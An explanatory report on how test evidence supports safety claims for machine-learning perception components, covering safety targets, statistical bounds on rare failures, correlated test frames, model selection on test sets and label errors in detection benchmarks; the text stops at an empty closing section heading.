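# Evidence for the safety of machine-learning components: measurement error, data bias, test coverage and synthetic data

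## What must a test result show before a machine-learning component can be called safe?

A machine-learning component is a part of a larger system, and it gets its behaviour from training on examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Such components can find pedestrians in car camera images, read airfield signs or mark suspicious areas in medical scans. Where a wrong output could injure someone, the maker must provide a safety demonstration, which is the full argument and evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Much of that evidence comes from tests in which engineers run the trained model on a set of inputs, compare each output with a reference label (the answer that a human annotator or an instrument supplied) and count the errors.

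Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, trained a camera-based object detector on BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 annotated driving images, and evaluated it on the collection's 10,000 validation images. The detector found 16,101 of the labelled people and missed 8,549, so its recall, the share of real objects that a model detects, was 65.3%. This figure alone cannot show whether the detector is good enough for a car, because it counts every labelled person alike, although a miss matters far more ten metres ahead of the car than on a distant pavement. It also averages over weather and light. Recall was 65.0% in clear daylight, but in fog at dawn or dusk the detector found only 5 of 22 people.

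Testing a car in fog matters only if the car will drive in fog. The conditions in which a system has to work form its operating domain, which road-vehicle standards call the operational design domain (ODD). *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety demonstration for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system for pedestrians that runs in a simulator. SMIRK's operating domain is deliberately small: single-lane rural asphalt roads, clear daytime weather, speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. An operational profile adds the probability that each condition occurs in use. Two fleets with the same operating domain can have very different profiles if, for example, one drives in fog much more often.

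### From a system target to a component target

Safety engineers decide how often a hazardous event may happen and divide that allowance among the parts of the system that could cause it. The share given to a component such as a pedestrian detector is its safety target, which is the highest probability of a safety-related failure that the component may have, with a required level of confidence. A safety-related failure is a wrong output of the kind that could lead to harm. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, points out that "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too superficial a requirement. Engineers also have to state what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and behind how much cover the detector must still find one, and how many misses in a row the vehicle can tolerate.

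Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, treat the permitted probability of a crash through misperception as a "risk budget" divided among hazardous situations. The risk in each situation is the product of three factors: how often the vehicle meets the situation, how often the component then misperceives it badly enough to matter, and how often such a misperception ends in a crash. Only the second factor depends mainly on the component. Their example is a car approaching a stopped vehicle, with a LiDAR (laser ranging) detector running at ten frames a second. The tracking software stops tracking the vehicle ahead only after nine consecutive misses, and the car must then fail to brake for five more frames before a collision becomes unavoidable. One missed frame is therefore harmless, and the dangerous event is at least fourteen misses in an approach of up to 55 frames.

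*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a per-image requirement from a system safety target, using a system that warns pilots about no-entry signs while the aircraft taxis. Regulatory guidance allows a failure of minor severity with a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree, which traces a system failure back to combinations of component failures, allows the sign detector a failure probability of at most 2×10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. The detector gets 12 images in which to find a sign, and the software confirms the sign if at least 6 of them produce a detection, so the component fails when it misses 7 or more. If the model misses each image with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the binomial formula gives a failure probability of about 5×10⁻⁵, well below the limit. Under these assumptions, 90% recall per image is enough to meet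 the requirement of 99.98% reliability per sign, and the highest acceptable miss probability per image is about 0.124.

That relaxation depends on misses being independent from one image to the next. If glare or an odd mounting hides a sign in all twelve images whenever it hides it in one, the probability of missing the sign is 0.1, which is 500 times the target, even though the model's measured recall is still 90%. Salay and colleagues describe the same problem in their own case, where rain may disturb each frame separately but a car with an unusual surface remains unusual in every frame. SMIRK's requirements address the problem more directly. They allow a miss rate of at most 7% within 50 metres, and they add that in 99% of five-image sequences the detector must not miss any pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one image. A test can check this second requirement without assuming independence.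 However, Borg and colleagues adapted most of their numerical targets from earlier publications instead of deriving them from a permitted crash rate, so the link to harm is weaker than in Pai's example.

An assurance case brings this evidence together in a structured, reviewable argument that links it to a top-level safety claim through intermediate claims. SMIRK's assurance case has five intermediate claims: the requirements on the detector are the right ones, the data suit those requirements, the training was sound, the finished model passes tests on data kept away from training, and the model still performs once installed in the braking system. Thirty-four documents, data sets and other items support these claims. Salay and colleagues follow computer scientist John Rushby's suggestion that the steps between claims should be strictly deductive. Statistical uncertainty then enters mainly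 at the bottom of the argument, where a test result supports a claim directly by generalising from a sample. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), for instance, bases the claim that a traffic-cone detector performs well enough on a recall of 95.66%, from 2,334 cones found and 106 missed. It then adds further uncertainty by hand, because a large count cannot show that the data set was good.

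### Why a learned component gets a probability

Pai explains that the guidelines for conventional aircraft software deliberately avoid assigning it a failure probability. Developers must instead follow a process for finding and correcting errors, which is stricter when a possible failure would be more severe, and only hardware has to meet numerical targets.

Once training has stopped, a learned model resembles other software in that the same image always produces the same output, right or wrong, and nothing wears out. Its failures are still a matter of chance, because nobody knows which image the camera will deliver next. A model that is wrong about certain images will fail as often as those images turn up, so Pai defines a model's failure probability as the summed probability of all the inputs it gets wrong.

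One could define the same quantity for an ordinary program with a bug, but engineers can repair that program when they find that it departs from its written specification. A learned component has a set of training examples in place of a specification, and that set is always incomplete, according to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). The report concludes that perception systems of this type will never be perfect and that designers must plan for their errors. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) likewise holds that nobody can rule out an occasional missed object, so engineers must estimate how probable a miss is and, because data are scarce, quantify the uncertainty of that estimate. Pai expects aviation rules to require a target for this kind of probability in addition to the strict development process.

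### The measured rate and the actual rate

Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, set out formally what a test has to establish. The ideal would be a guarantee without exceptions:

$$\forall i \in I:\quad A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i))$$

Here $I$ is the set of all possible inputs and $i$ is one of them, say a single camera image. $A(i)$ means that the assumptions hold for this input: the car is inside its operating domain and the camera works as intended. $M$ is the model and $M(i)$ its output. $G$ is the safety guarantee, for example that the output does not lead the car to drive on towards a pedestrian. No realistic detector achieves this for every image, so the claim becomes one about probability:

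$$\frac{\sum_{i \in I,\; A(i) \wedge G(i, M(i))} \mathbb{P}_{ODD}(i)}{\sum_{i \in I,\; A(i)} \mathbb{P}_{ODD}(i)} \;\geq\; AC$$

$\mathbb{P}_{ODD}$ is the most detailed form of the operational profile. It assigns a probability to each input, and these probabilities add up to one. The lower sum is the total probability of the inputs that satisfy the assumptions, and the upper sum is the total probability of those for which the guarantee also holds. $AC$, the acceptance criterion, is the lowest tolerable probability of success, so $1 - AC$ is the highest tolerable probability of failure.

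Nobody can calculate this fraction for a car in traffic. There is no list of all possible images, their probabilities are unknown, and a stored image cannot reveal whether a car would have hit someone. A test yields a different fraction:

$$\frac{\#\{j \in I : A(j) \wedge P(j, M(j))\}}{\#\{j \in I : A(j)\}}$$

Here $j$ runs only over the finite number of inputs in the test set, and $\#$ means "the number of". $P$, which is unrelated to the probability $\mathbb{P}_{ODD}$, is a property that engineers can measure, such as whether the model drew a box around the labelled person. Herd and Burton treat the two fractions as approximately equal, and the safety demonstration must justify this approximation. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), Burton and Herd call the unknown difference between the measured and actual failure rates the "assurance gap".

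Part of the gap comes from substituting $P$ for $G$, and the error can go either way. A miss at 150 metres violates the measurable property but endangers nobody, whereas a pedestrian who is recognised correctly but located a metre off may count as a success and still lead to late braking. Another part arises because the second fraction gives every test input the same weight, while the claim requires weighting inputs by how common they are on the road. In the test by Herd and colleagues, people in fog at dawn or dusk made up less than 0.1% of all labelled people. If they made up a tenth of the people that a particular fleet meets, and the recall in each condition stayed the same, the same detector's overall recall would drop from 65.3% to about 61%.

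Even a well-chosen property and a sensible weighting leave several ways for the measured rate to go wrong:

- Too few samples make the rate a matter of luck: a truck in fog at night occurred exactly once in the same test set, the detector missed it, and the resulting recall of 0% is next to worthless.
- Wrong reference labels corrupt the score itself, since a detector that overlooks the same pedestrian as the annotator did loses no marks.
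- Unrepresentative data shift the result systematically, as when a medical-imaging system from a university hospital goes to work among patients of a very different kind.
- Untested conditions contribute no errors to the count, however badly the model would do in them.
- Artificial data may lack whatever it is in a real street that confuses the model.

### Where the uncertainty sits

Herd and Burton arrange doubts about a test result in three layers, each of which depends on the next. Their example is a network that classifies pedestrians with 99% accuracy on a benchmark. Even if the rest of the vehicle can tolerate the 1% of errors, that figure may not be enough to support a safety argument. The model layer concerns whether the network reacts alike to similar images and whether its confidence scores match how often it is right. The answers come from data, so they depend on the data layer,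 which concerns the accuracy of the labels and the choice of images. Judging whether that choice is adequate requires a description of what the images should cover, which belongs to the third layer, the input space and task.

SMIRK shows how every test can miss an omission at this last layer. Borg and colleagues based their description of the pedestrian population on the simulator's catalogue of figures, in which all children are boys and all road workers are men. They also limited the task to people in upright poses. A test set can therefore match the description completely yet contain no girls and nobody lying on the road, and their absence will not lower the recall measured on it. The researchers state the restriction openly, and it does no harm in a simulator, but on a public road it would leave a gap in the safety claim that more test images of the same sort could not close.

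Burton and Herd argue that uncertainty becomes harder to quantify the further it lies from the raw measurement. Engineers can calculate a confidence interval for sampling error, but they have to use judgement to decide whether they have thought of everything a pedestrian can look like. For that problem, Burton and Herd recommend changing the task, either by letting the system detect every obstacle, human or not, or by restricting the conditions in which it operates.

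A second distinction, between chance variation and lack of knowledge, applies across the layers. More information reduces lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) but not chance variation (aleatoric uncertainty). The National Academies count noise in measurements and annotations, and a camera's inability to see round a corner, as chance variation, and insufficient data as lack of knowledge. The boundary can move, since a better sensor removes some of the noise. The detector in fog has both kinds of uncertainty. Even if its true recall there were known to be exactly 23%, whether it detected the next pedestrian would still be a matter of chance. Its true recall is also unknown, and after 22 observations could well be 10% or 40%.

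A small test sample can account for most of the risk in a safety calculation. Salay and colleagues found that their LiDAR detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 frames from ordinary scenes and 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded ones. But a 99% confidence bound, which allows for the size of each sample, puts the miss rate at up to 6.7% in ordinary scenes and up to 11.0% in crowded ones. Because a dangerous approach requires fourteen misses, this difference in miss rate produces a much larger difference in risk. With the bounds, the probability of a dangerous approach is about 1 in 87,000 for ordinary scenes and 1 in 500 for crowded ones. With the measured 4.5%, the same formula would give roughly 1 in 10 million for crowded scenes. As a result, crowded scenes make up about 4% of the driving but almost nine tenths of the total risk. The final bound of 2.2×10⁻⁷ per frame permits one crash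 in about 5,000 kilometres at 40 km/h. Most of that permitted risk comes from having only 67 crowded frames, and testing a thousand more with the same miss rate would remove nearly all of it without any change to the detector.

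## How much can a finite test set show about rare failures?

The three misses among Salay and colleagues' 67 crowded frames are compatible with a wide range of true miss rates. The usual way to find that range assumes that every test input is an independent draw from the operational profile and that the component fails on each with the same unknown probability $p$. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, call $p$ the probability of misclassification per random input. They distinguish tests that estimate $p$ from debugging tests, in which engineers try to find as many errors as possible. A set of images chosen to be difficult is good for debugging, but its failure rate is not an estimate of $p$.

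### The exact bound and the zero-failure rule

Suppose $k$ failures occur in $n$ tests. A high value of $p$ would have made so few failures unlikely, and the exact upper bound $p_U$ is the value at which the probability of $k$ or fewer failures has dropped to $1-C$, where $C$ is the required confidence:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i}=1-C$$

Each term is the binomial probability of exactly $i$ failures. Statisticians call the result the Clopper–Pearson bound. If the test produces no failures, only the term for $i=0$ remains, and the equation turns into a rule for the number of tests:

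$$(1-p)^n\le 1-C\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

If a stop-sign detector may fail on at most 1 sign in 500 ($p=0.002$) and the required confidence is 99.99%, the rule gives $9.2103/0.002002$, or about 4,600 signs without a failure. For a limit of one in a million at 95% confidence, it gives about 3 million inputs. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.99% roughly triples the number of tests, whereas a limit ten times lower always requires ten times as many. If the plan allows for one failure, the stop-sign test grows to about 5,900 signs and the one-in-a-million test to about 4.7 million inputs.

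Engineers often replace the binomial distribution with a normal (bell-shaped) one, which is easier to calculate but inaccurate when failures are few. Salay and colleagues' 99% bound of 11.0% for crowded scenes matches the normal approximation for 3 misses in 67 frames. The exact formula gives 14.2%, which raises the calculated probability of a dangerous approach in these scenes from about 1 in 500 to about 1 in 50.

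Pai's relaxation reduces the amount of testing needed for the airfield-sign detector. Under the rule, a direct test of the limit of 2×10⁻⁴ per taxi operation would need about 15,000 operations without a failure at 95% confidence. With the relaxation, 600 images with 60 misses are enough to show that the miss rate per image is below 0.124. However, those 600 images do not test the independence assumption on which the relaxation depends.

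### A confidence bound is not the probability of being safe

A 95% confidence bound on the failure rate means that if the true rate were above that limit, the test would give a result this good at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the component has a 95% chance of being safe. Suppose manufacturers submit 1,000 models, of which 980 have a failure rate just above the limit and 20 never fail. The test passes about 49 of the bad models and all 20 good ones, so a model that passes has only a 29% chance of being good.

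To obtain a probability for the failure rate itself, an assessor needs Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior distribution (what the assessor believed before the test) and updates it with the results. The convenient choice here is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. After $k$ failures in $n$ tests, the updated or posterior distribution is again a Beta distribution:

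$$p \mid k,n\;\sim\;\text{Beta}(a+k,\;b+n-k)$$

With $a=b=1$ the prior is uniform, so all failure rates between 0 and 1 are equally likely before testing. If no failures occur, the posterior probability that the rate lies below $u$ is $1-(1-u)^{n+1}$. This formula requires one test fewer than the zero-failure rule, so the two methods give almost the same number of tests, although their results mean different things. The number also depends on the prior. Like the uniform prior, the Jeffreys prior, with $a=b=\tfrac12$, is a standard way to express ignorance, but it gives more weight to very small rates. With it, about 1.9 million failure-free tests would support the one-in-a-million claim, instead of 3 million.

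### Targets that no test can reach

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, calculated how long it would take to test flight-critical software directly. Suppose a program is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure must then be about 10¹⁰ hours, so a single copy would run for over a million years, on average, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years, and one failure gives only a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate.

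Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could fix each bug as it appeared and extrapolate the improving trend. They fitted a trend to six programs from an earlier experiment. By that trend, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Testing takes less time for systems that act rarely. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to 1.3 years. A perception model can likewise process stored images faster than a car records them, but Butler and Finelli add that somebody must also determine whether each output was correct. For camera images, that means producing labels.

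Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a Bayesian route. If an assessor starts with no belief about the failure rate and a program has run for $t_0$ hours without failure, the probability that it survives another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure and a one-in-ten chance of running another 9,000. An assessor who wants an even chance of a billion further hours without failure must first observe a billion such hours. A good record for the development method adds little assurance. If the method succeeded in ten out of ten earlier projects, the expected probability that it succeeds again is only 11/12. The target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour matters in practice, because even at that rate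 a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study of self-driving cars for the research organisation RAND. Its benchmark is the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Under the zero-failure rule, the cars must drive 275 million miles without a death to give 95% confidence that they are no more deadly than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. When deaths do occur, estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are some seventy times as frequent as deaths, so a few million miles can be enough to test the injury rate.

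*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that these estimates rest on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The 275 million miles comes from the exact binomial formula, so the objection does not apply to it. The objection hardly affects the 8.8 billion miles, over which Kalra and Paddock expect 96 deaths, and they use the normal approximation only above 30 deaths. With a single death, the approximation would mislead. One death in 243 million miles would seem to show that the cars were safer than people, although the exact formula requires 275 million miles even with no deaths.

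Driverless cars have now covered such distances, but their record does not meet Kalra and Paddock's condition. Waymo, the robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026), a motorcyclist died in September 2025 after running into the back of a Waymo car, falling and being struck by another vehicle. The human benchmark counts deaths regardless of blame, so this one counts, and with one death the exact bound requires about 435 million miles. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) notes that the company still has too few miles to isolate fatal crashes in its statistics. The same miles are enough to compare crashes with injuries. Waymo calculates that it had 82% fewer of these than human drivers would have had, and the US insurers'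 research institute found 81% fewer per mile in a separate study of 50 million miles.

### Worst-case priors

If tests alone cannot support a claim about rare failures, earlier evidence has to provide part of the support. Littlewood and Strigini warned that the conclusion would then depend mostly on the prior. To conclude after a thousand hours of testing that a system has an even chance of running a million hours without failure, someone essentially has to believe it before testing starts. A complete prior also contains much that nobody can justify, because it assigns a probability to every conceivable range of failure rates.

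Conservative Bayesian inference reduces the second problem. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the calculation uses the prior consistent with them that gives the lowest confidence in the claim. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), the assessor states two beliefs. The first is that, with probability $\theta$, the system already meets an engineering goal $\epsilon$, which is stricter than the limit $p$ to be demonstrated. The second is that the failure rate cannot be lower than some floor, since even a car with perfect software can burst a tyre.

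When no failures occur, the worst prior places the probability $\theta$ exactly at $\epsilon$ and all the rest just above $p$, because a system that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest kind to expose by testing. The resulting confidence $c$ follows from

$$\frac{c}{1-c}=\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\left(\frac{1-\epsilon}{1-p}\right)^{n}$$

The left side is the odds that the claim is true after $n$ failure-free tests, and the first factor on the right is the odds before testing. Zhao and colleagues apply this to Kalra and Paddock's problem, with the goal of being a hundred times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% sure the goal is met starts at odds of 9 to 1. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the test only has to roughly double the odds, and 69 million miles are enough instead of the classical rule's 275 million. An assessor who is 10% sure starts at 1 to 9 and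 needs 476 million miles.

The reduction in testing shrinks as the required confidence rises. For the stop-sign detector at 99.99% confidence, a 90% prior belief in a failure rate of 0.0002 reduces the number of tests only from 4,600 to about 3,900, because the data must still raise the odds more than a thousandfold. No test, however long, can support a limit stricter than $\epsilon$, because the stated beliefs give no reason to trust one.

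The result therefore depends on whether the 90% is justified. Zhao and colleagues would base it on simple safety subsystems that contain no machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means. Dong and colleagues propose using evidence about the model itself. They measure how often it changes its answer within small regions around known inputs, and weight the regions by the operational profile. Under either proposal, $\theta$ is still not a measured quantity. The method prevents assumptions from going unnoticed, but any error in the assessor's stated belief carries over into the result. The method is also conservative only for the exact question asked. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst-case prior for confidence in a limit on the failure rate can give an overoptimistic answer about the expected failure rate.

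A single failure greatly changes the mileage required. To support a limit of 4.12×10⁻⁹ deaths per mile after one death, the optimistic assessor needs 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. In the worst case, a system that met its goal would now be so safe that a death was almost impossible, so the death is strong evidence that the goal was not met. The strength of that evidence depends on the floor, which Zhao and colleagues set at 10⁻¹⁵. With a floor of 10⁻¹², the same formula gives about 2.2 billion miles, although no road test could show which floor is right.

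Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can veto a car's planned manoeuvre and can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. If the assessor sets a lower bound only on the total failure rate, a single failure of known type reduces the conservative confidence to zero, and no amount of later success restores it. This happens because the assessor's stated beliefs allow for the possibility that a good monitor never makes that type of error, in which case a monitor that makes it can't be good. Confidence can recover if the assessor sets a separate lower bound for each type. After about 9×10¹¹ correct classifications and one failure, recovery then takes some 10¹³ more correct classifications, a thousand times as many as for an assessor who was told only that a failure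 had happened. Leaving out the type of failure makes the assessment more optimistic.

### A hundred frames from one drive

All these formulas count independent tests, and consecutive video frames are far from independent. Let each drive supply $m$ frames, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between failures on two frames of the same drive: 0 if they are unrelated, 1 if all the frames of a drive succeed or fail together. The variance of the measured failure rate is then larger than for independent frames by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

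$$D=1+(m-1)\rho,\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{D}$$

A test set of 100,000 frames might contain 100 frames from each of 1,000 drives. If the correlation between frames from the same drive is only 0.1, the design effect is $D=1+99\times0.1=10.9$, and the test set is equivalent to about 9,200 independent frames. If none of the frames failed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then about 3.3×10⁻⁴, compared with 3×10⁻⁵ if all the frames were independent.

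The factor of ten would arise, for example, if the detector worked perfectly on most drives but failed on a tenth of the frames in 0.3% of them. The correlation between frames from the same drive would then be about 0.1, and the overall failure rate would be 3×10⁻⁴. A sample of 1,000 drives would have a 5% chance of containing no bad drive, in which case none of the 100,000 frames would show a failure. Doubling the number of drives would double the evidence, but recording more of each drive would hardly help. At the same correlation, 1,000 frames per drive would yield a million frames, equivalent to about 9,900 independent ones.

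In practice, $\rho$ has to be estimated from failures, so a test without failures gives no information about it. Counting drives is safer. If 1,000 independent drives pass without a failed frame, the share of drives with any failure is below 0.3% at 95% confidence, regardless of how frames within a drive depend on one another. This claim is weaker than one about frames, but it requires fewer assumptions. The bound does not hold if the drives resemble one another, for example because one car drove the same route all summer.

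Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, add dependence between runs to conservative Bayesian inference through an extra unknown, the probability that the next run fails when the last one did. Salako and Muhammad take a similar approach, letting the assessor be less than certain that the tests are independent. In their example, confidence that the failure rate is below 1% at first rises with every failure-free result, but later falls and eventually approaches zero. A reliable system would produce a very long sequence of runs without failures, but so would an unreliable one in a long spell of easy conditions, and under the worst-case prior this second explanation eventually outweighs the first. The more certain the assessor is of independence, the later the decline begins. Evidence that the conditions varied is needed to settle which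 explanation is right, because more data of the same kind cannot.

### Choosing a model on its own test set

The zero-failure rule also assumes that engineers chose the model before seeing any test results. Suppose instead that they try twenty models, each with a failure rate just above the limit, on a test with 95% confidence. Each model has a 5% chance of passing. If their failures are unrelated, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, and the engineers then put a model that exceeds the limit into the car. Models trained on the same data tend to fail on the same images, which lowers this chance, but not all the way to 5%.

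Measured rates have the same problem. If twenty models all fail on 1% of inputs and each is tested on 1,000 images, the average count is ten failures, but the lowest of the twenty counts averages fewer than five. Someone who selects the model with the fewest failures and reports its measured failure rate will therefore, on average, report less than half the true rate.

When the number of candidate models is known in advance, the Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error probability by that number. For twenty models, 5% becomes 0.25%, and the zero-failure rule then requires twice as many tests, about 6 million for the one-in-a-million claim. The correction holds even if the models' failures are related.

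Candidates are harder to count when each new version depends on how the last one scored. After ten yes-or-no answers from the test set, development could have ended in any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different models, and dividing the 5% by 1,024 makes the test about 3.3 times as long. Exact scores give more information than yes-or-no answers, so the number of possible models grows faster. No such correction applies once engineers have looked at the failed images and trained the model on them, because the test set is no longer independent of the model.

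Sequestered data avoid the problem. A separate team keeps a test set that the developers never see, and runs the finished model on it once. If the model fails and the developers learn why, the team needs a new set to test that model's successors. Extending a test after a failure also makes it easier to pass. Suppose engineers plan to test 3 million inputs with no failure allowed, see one failure, and continue to the 4.7 million inputs required when one failure is allowed. A component exactly at the limit can now pass at either stage, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%. To keep that probability at 5%, the engineers have to write the extension into the plan before the test starts.

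Tests run before a model was repaired may be weaker evidence about the repaired version. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only another long run without failures can show that it did not. Zhao and colleagues calculate the effect for a car whose previous version completed the 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the update made nothing worse, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs 19 million, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the old version's requirement because the assessor no longer has a direct belief that the car meets its engineering goal, only a belief that it is probably no worse than its predecessor.

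## What happens when the labels and reference measurements are wrong?

A test records a failure when the model's output disagrees with the reference label, but sometimes the label is wrong. *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (Schubert, Kahl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four errors in the labels used for object detection. An annotator may miss an object, give it the wrong class, draw its box in the wrong place, or label background as an object. Even without carelessness, annotators can disagree about a blurred shape, and a reference instrument such as a laser scanner can record a position that is already out of date.

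### The direction of the bias

Suppose that 1,000 pedestrians appear in a test set and that the annotator labels 900 of them. The model's results might look like this:

| | Annotator labelled | Annotator overlooked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model found | 810 | 30 | 840 |
| Model missed | 90 | 70 | 160 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The test can use only the labelled column, so it gives a recall of 810/900, or 90%, although the true recall is 84%. The 30 unlabelled pedestrians that the model detected count as false alarms, which makes its precision (the share of its detections that are right) look worse than it is. The 70 pedestrians who were neither labelled nor detected do not appear in the results.

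Missing labels bias measured recall when the unlabelled objects are harder for the model to detect than the labelled ones. If the 100 unlabelled pedestrians had been no harder to detect than the rest, the model would have found 90 of them, and the measured 90% would have been correct. But small, distant and half-hidden people are difficult for both annotators and models. This also makes it hard to estimate how many people both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations from two counts, using a formula that assumes the counts are independent. Here, that formula would give 90 × 30/810, or about 3, when the true number is 70.

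The other label errors mostly make a model look worse. If someone labels a bush as a pedestrian, a model that correctly ignores the bush is scored as missing a pedestrian. A label with the wrong class or position can cause a correct detection to be counted as both a miss and a false alarm. However, if the training labels contain the same systematic mistake as the test labels, the model may learn the mistake and score well for repeating it.

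### Four benchmarks labelled again

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) made the largest measurement of these errors so far in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*. They re-annotated about 27,500 images from four public data sets: KITTI and Cityscapes (street scenes), and COCO and Pascal VOC (everyday scenes). This took 5,000 paid hours. For each image and class, three annotators in turn marked every possible object with a point, each adding what the previous ones had missed. Two more drew or corrected a box around each point, and at least 11 then voted on the class of the object in the box. For the Cityscapes training images, annotators only added objects to the existing labels.

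Experts searched 600 random images from each data set, or all 500 validation images for Cityscapes, to find out how many objects were still missing. The researchers also compared the old and new labels directly, once using all objects that a majority of annotators agreed on, and once using only objects at least 40 pixels high with at least 80% agreement.

| Data set | Objects missing from old labels | Objects missing from new labels | Missing labels found, all objects | Missing labels found, stricter setting |
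|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% | 22,710 (57.4%) | 961 (2.4%) |
| Pascal VOC | 18.6% | 9.3% | 3,654 (11.6%) | 761 (2.4%) |
| COCO | 13.1% | 6.1% | 16,219 (44.1%) | 2,685 (7.3%) |
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% | 5,249 (8.4%) | 2,229 (3.6%) |

The last two columns show percentages of the number of original labels. Misplaced boxes were the next most common error, at 4% to 21% of the original labels when all objects were counted. Wrong classes were rare, at up to 2.6% in KITTI and below 1% elsewhere.

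KITTI's missing-label rate is 57% or 1%, depending on what counts as an error. The dataset's makers marked parts of each image as "don't care" regions, where they labelled nothing and the usual scoring ignores detections. The 57% rate includes all 22,710 missing labels, about 71% of which lie in these regions. The 6,650 outside them equal 17% of the number of original labels, and the 397 of those that also meet the stricter setting equal 1%.

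Both filters limit what a test can show about safety. An adult 30 metres away is about 40 pixels high in KITTI's images, so the stricter setting leaves out most pedestrians beyond that distance, while the requirements for the SMIRK braking system extend to 80 metres. The "don't care" regions were deliberately left unlabelled, but a test that ignores them provides no evidence about the people in them.

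The COCO figures are less consistent. The new labels added 44% to the old ones, which implies that about 30% of all objects had been missing, but the experts' search gives 13.1%. The experts counted about 7.8 objects per image, whereas the new labels contain 10.3. The experts probably counted fewer of the objects in dense groups, which COCO often covers with a single box. Carrot labels, for example, increased from 371 to 2,039.

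The new labels are also incomplete. Of the 3,057 COCO boxes found only in the old labels, reviewers judged that two thirds marked valid objects the new annotators had missed. Restoring such boxes lowered the share of missing objects in COCO from 6.1% to 3.6%, but in KITTI only from 11.6% to 10.6%. These rates may still be too low, because only one expert searched each image and could have missed objects.

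Penquitt and colleagues scored six detectors on the old and new labels by average precision, which combines precision and recall over many confidence thresholds. On COCO and Pascal VOC every score fell, typically by a few points. Grounding DINO, the best detector on COCO, dropped from 56.9 to 52.1. On KITTI, the scores of the three detectors trained on its old labels fell much further, with RT-DETR dropping from 78.5 to 27.3. Grounding DINO, which had not been trained on KITTI, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 because many of its detections counted as false alarms under the old labels were real objects.

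On COCO and Pascal VOC, only closely ranked detectors changed places, so the researchers' description of the rankings as largely stable is fair for those datasets. But Grounding DINO moved from fourth to first on KITTI and from fourth to second on Cityscapes. Anyone who chose a detector for its score on the old KITTI labels would have chosen one that had learned to leave out the same objects as the labels did.

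### Searching for label errors with a model

Re-annotating everything is expensive, so earlier researchers used models to find suspicious labels. In *Automated Detection of Label Errors in Semantic Segmentation Datasets via Deep Learning*, Rottmann and Reese (2022) looked for regions where a network confidently predicted an object but the labels had none, and sent these to a human reviewer. On four real data sets, between 47.5% and 67.5% of the flagged regions were label errors. Schubert and colleagues ranked boxes by the model's loss, which measures how much its prediction disagrees with the label. They reviewed 200 suspected errors in each of several public data sets, and up to 71.5% were real.

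Penquitt and colleagues tested methods for finding label errors against thousands of known errors. On KITTI, ranking by loss had a precision of 21% and found 25% of the errors. A much simpler method, which ranks unmatched detections by the detector's own confidence, had a precision of 57% and found 62% of the errors.

Searches that start from the model's detections cannot find objects that both the model and the labels missed, which matters for safety. In the example with 1,000 pedestrians, such a search can recover the 30 whom only the model found but none of the 70 whom both missed. Adding those 30 to the labels makes measured recall 840/930, or 90.3%, which is further from the true 84% than before, even though the labels have improved. Searching with a different model helps only to the extent that it detects objects that the tested model misses.

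### When annotators disagree

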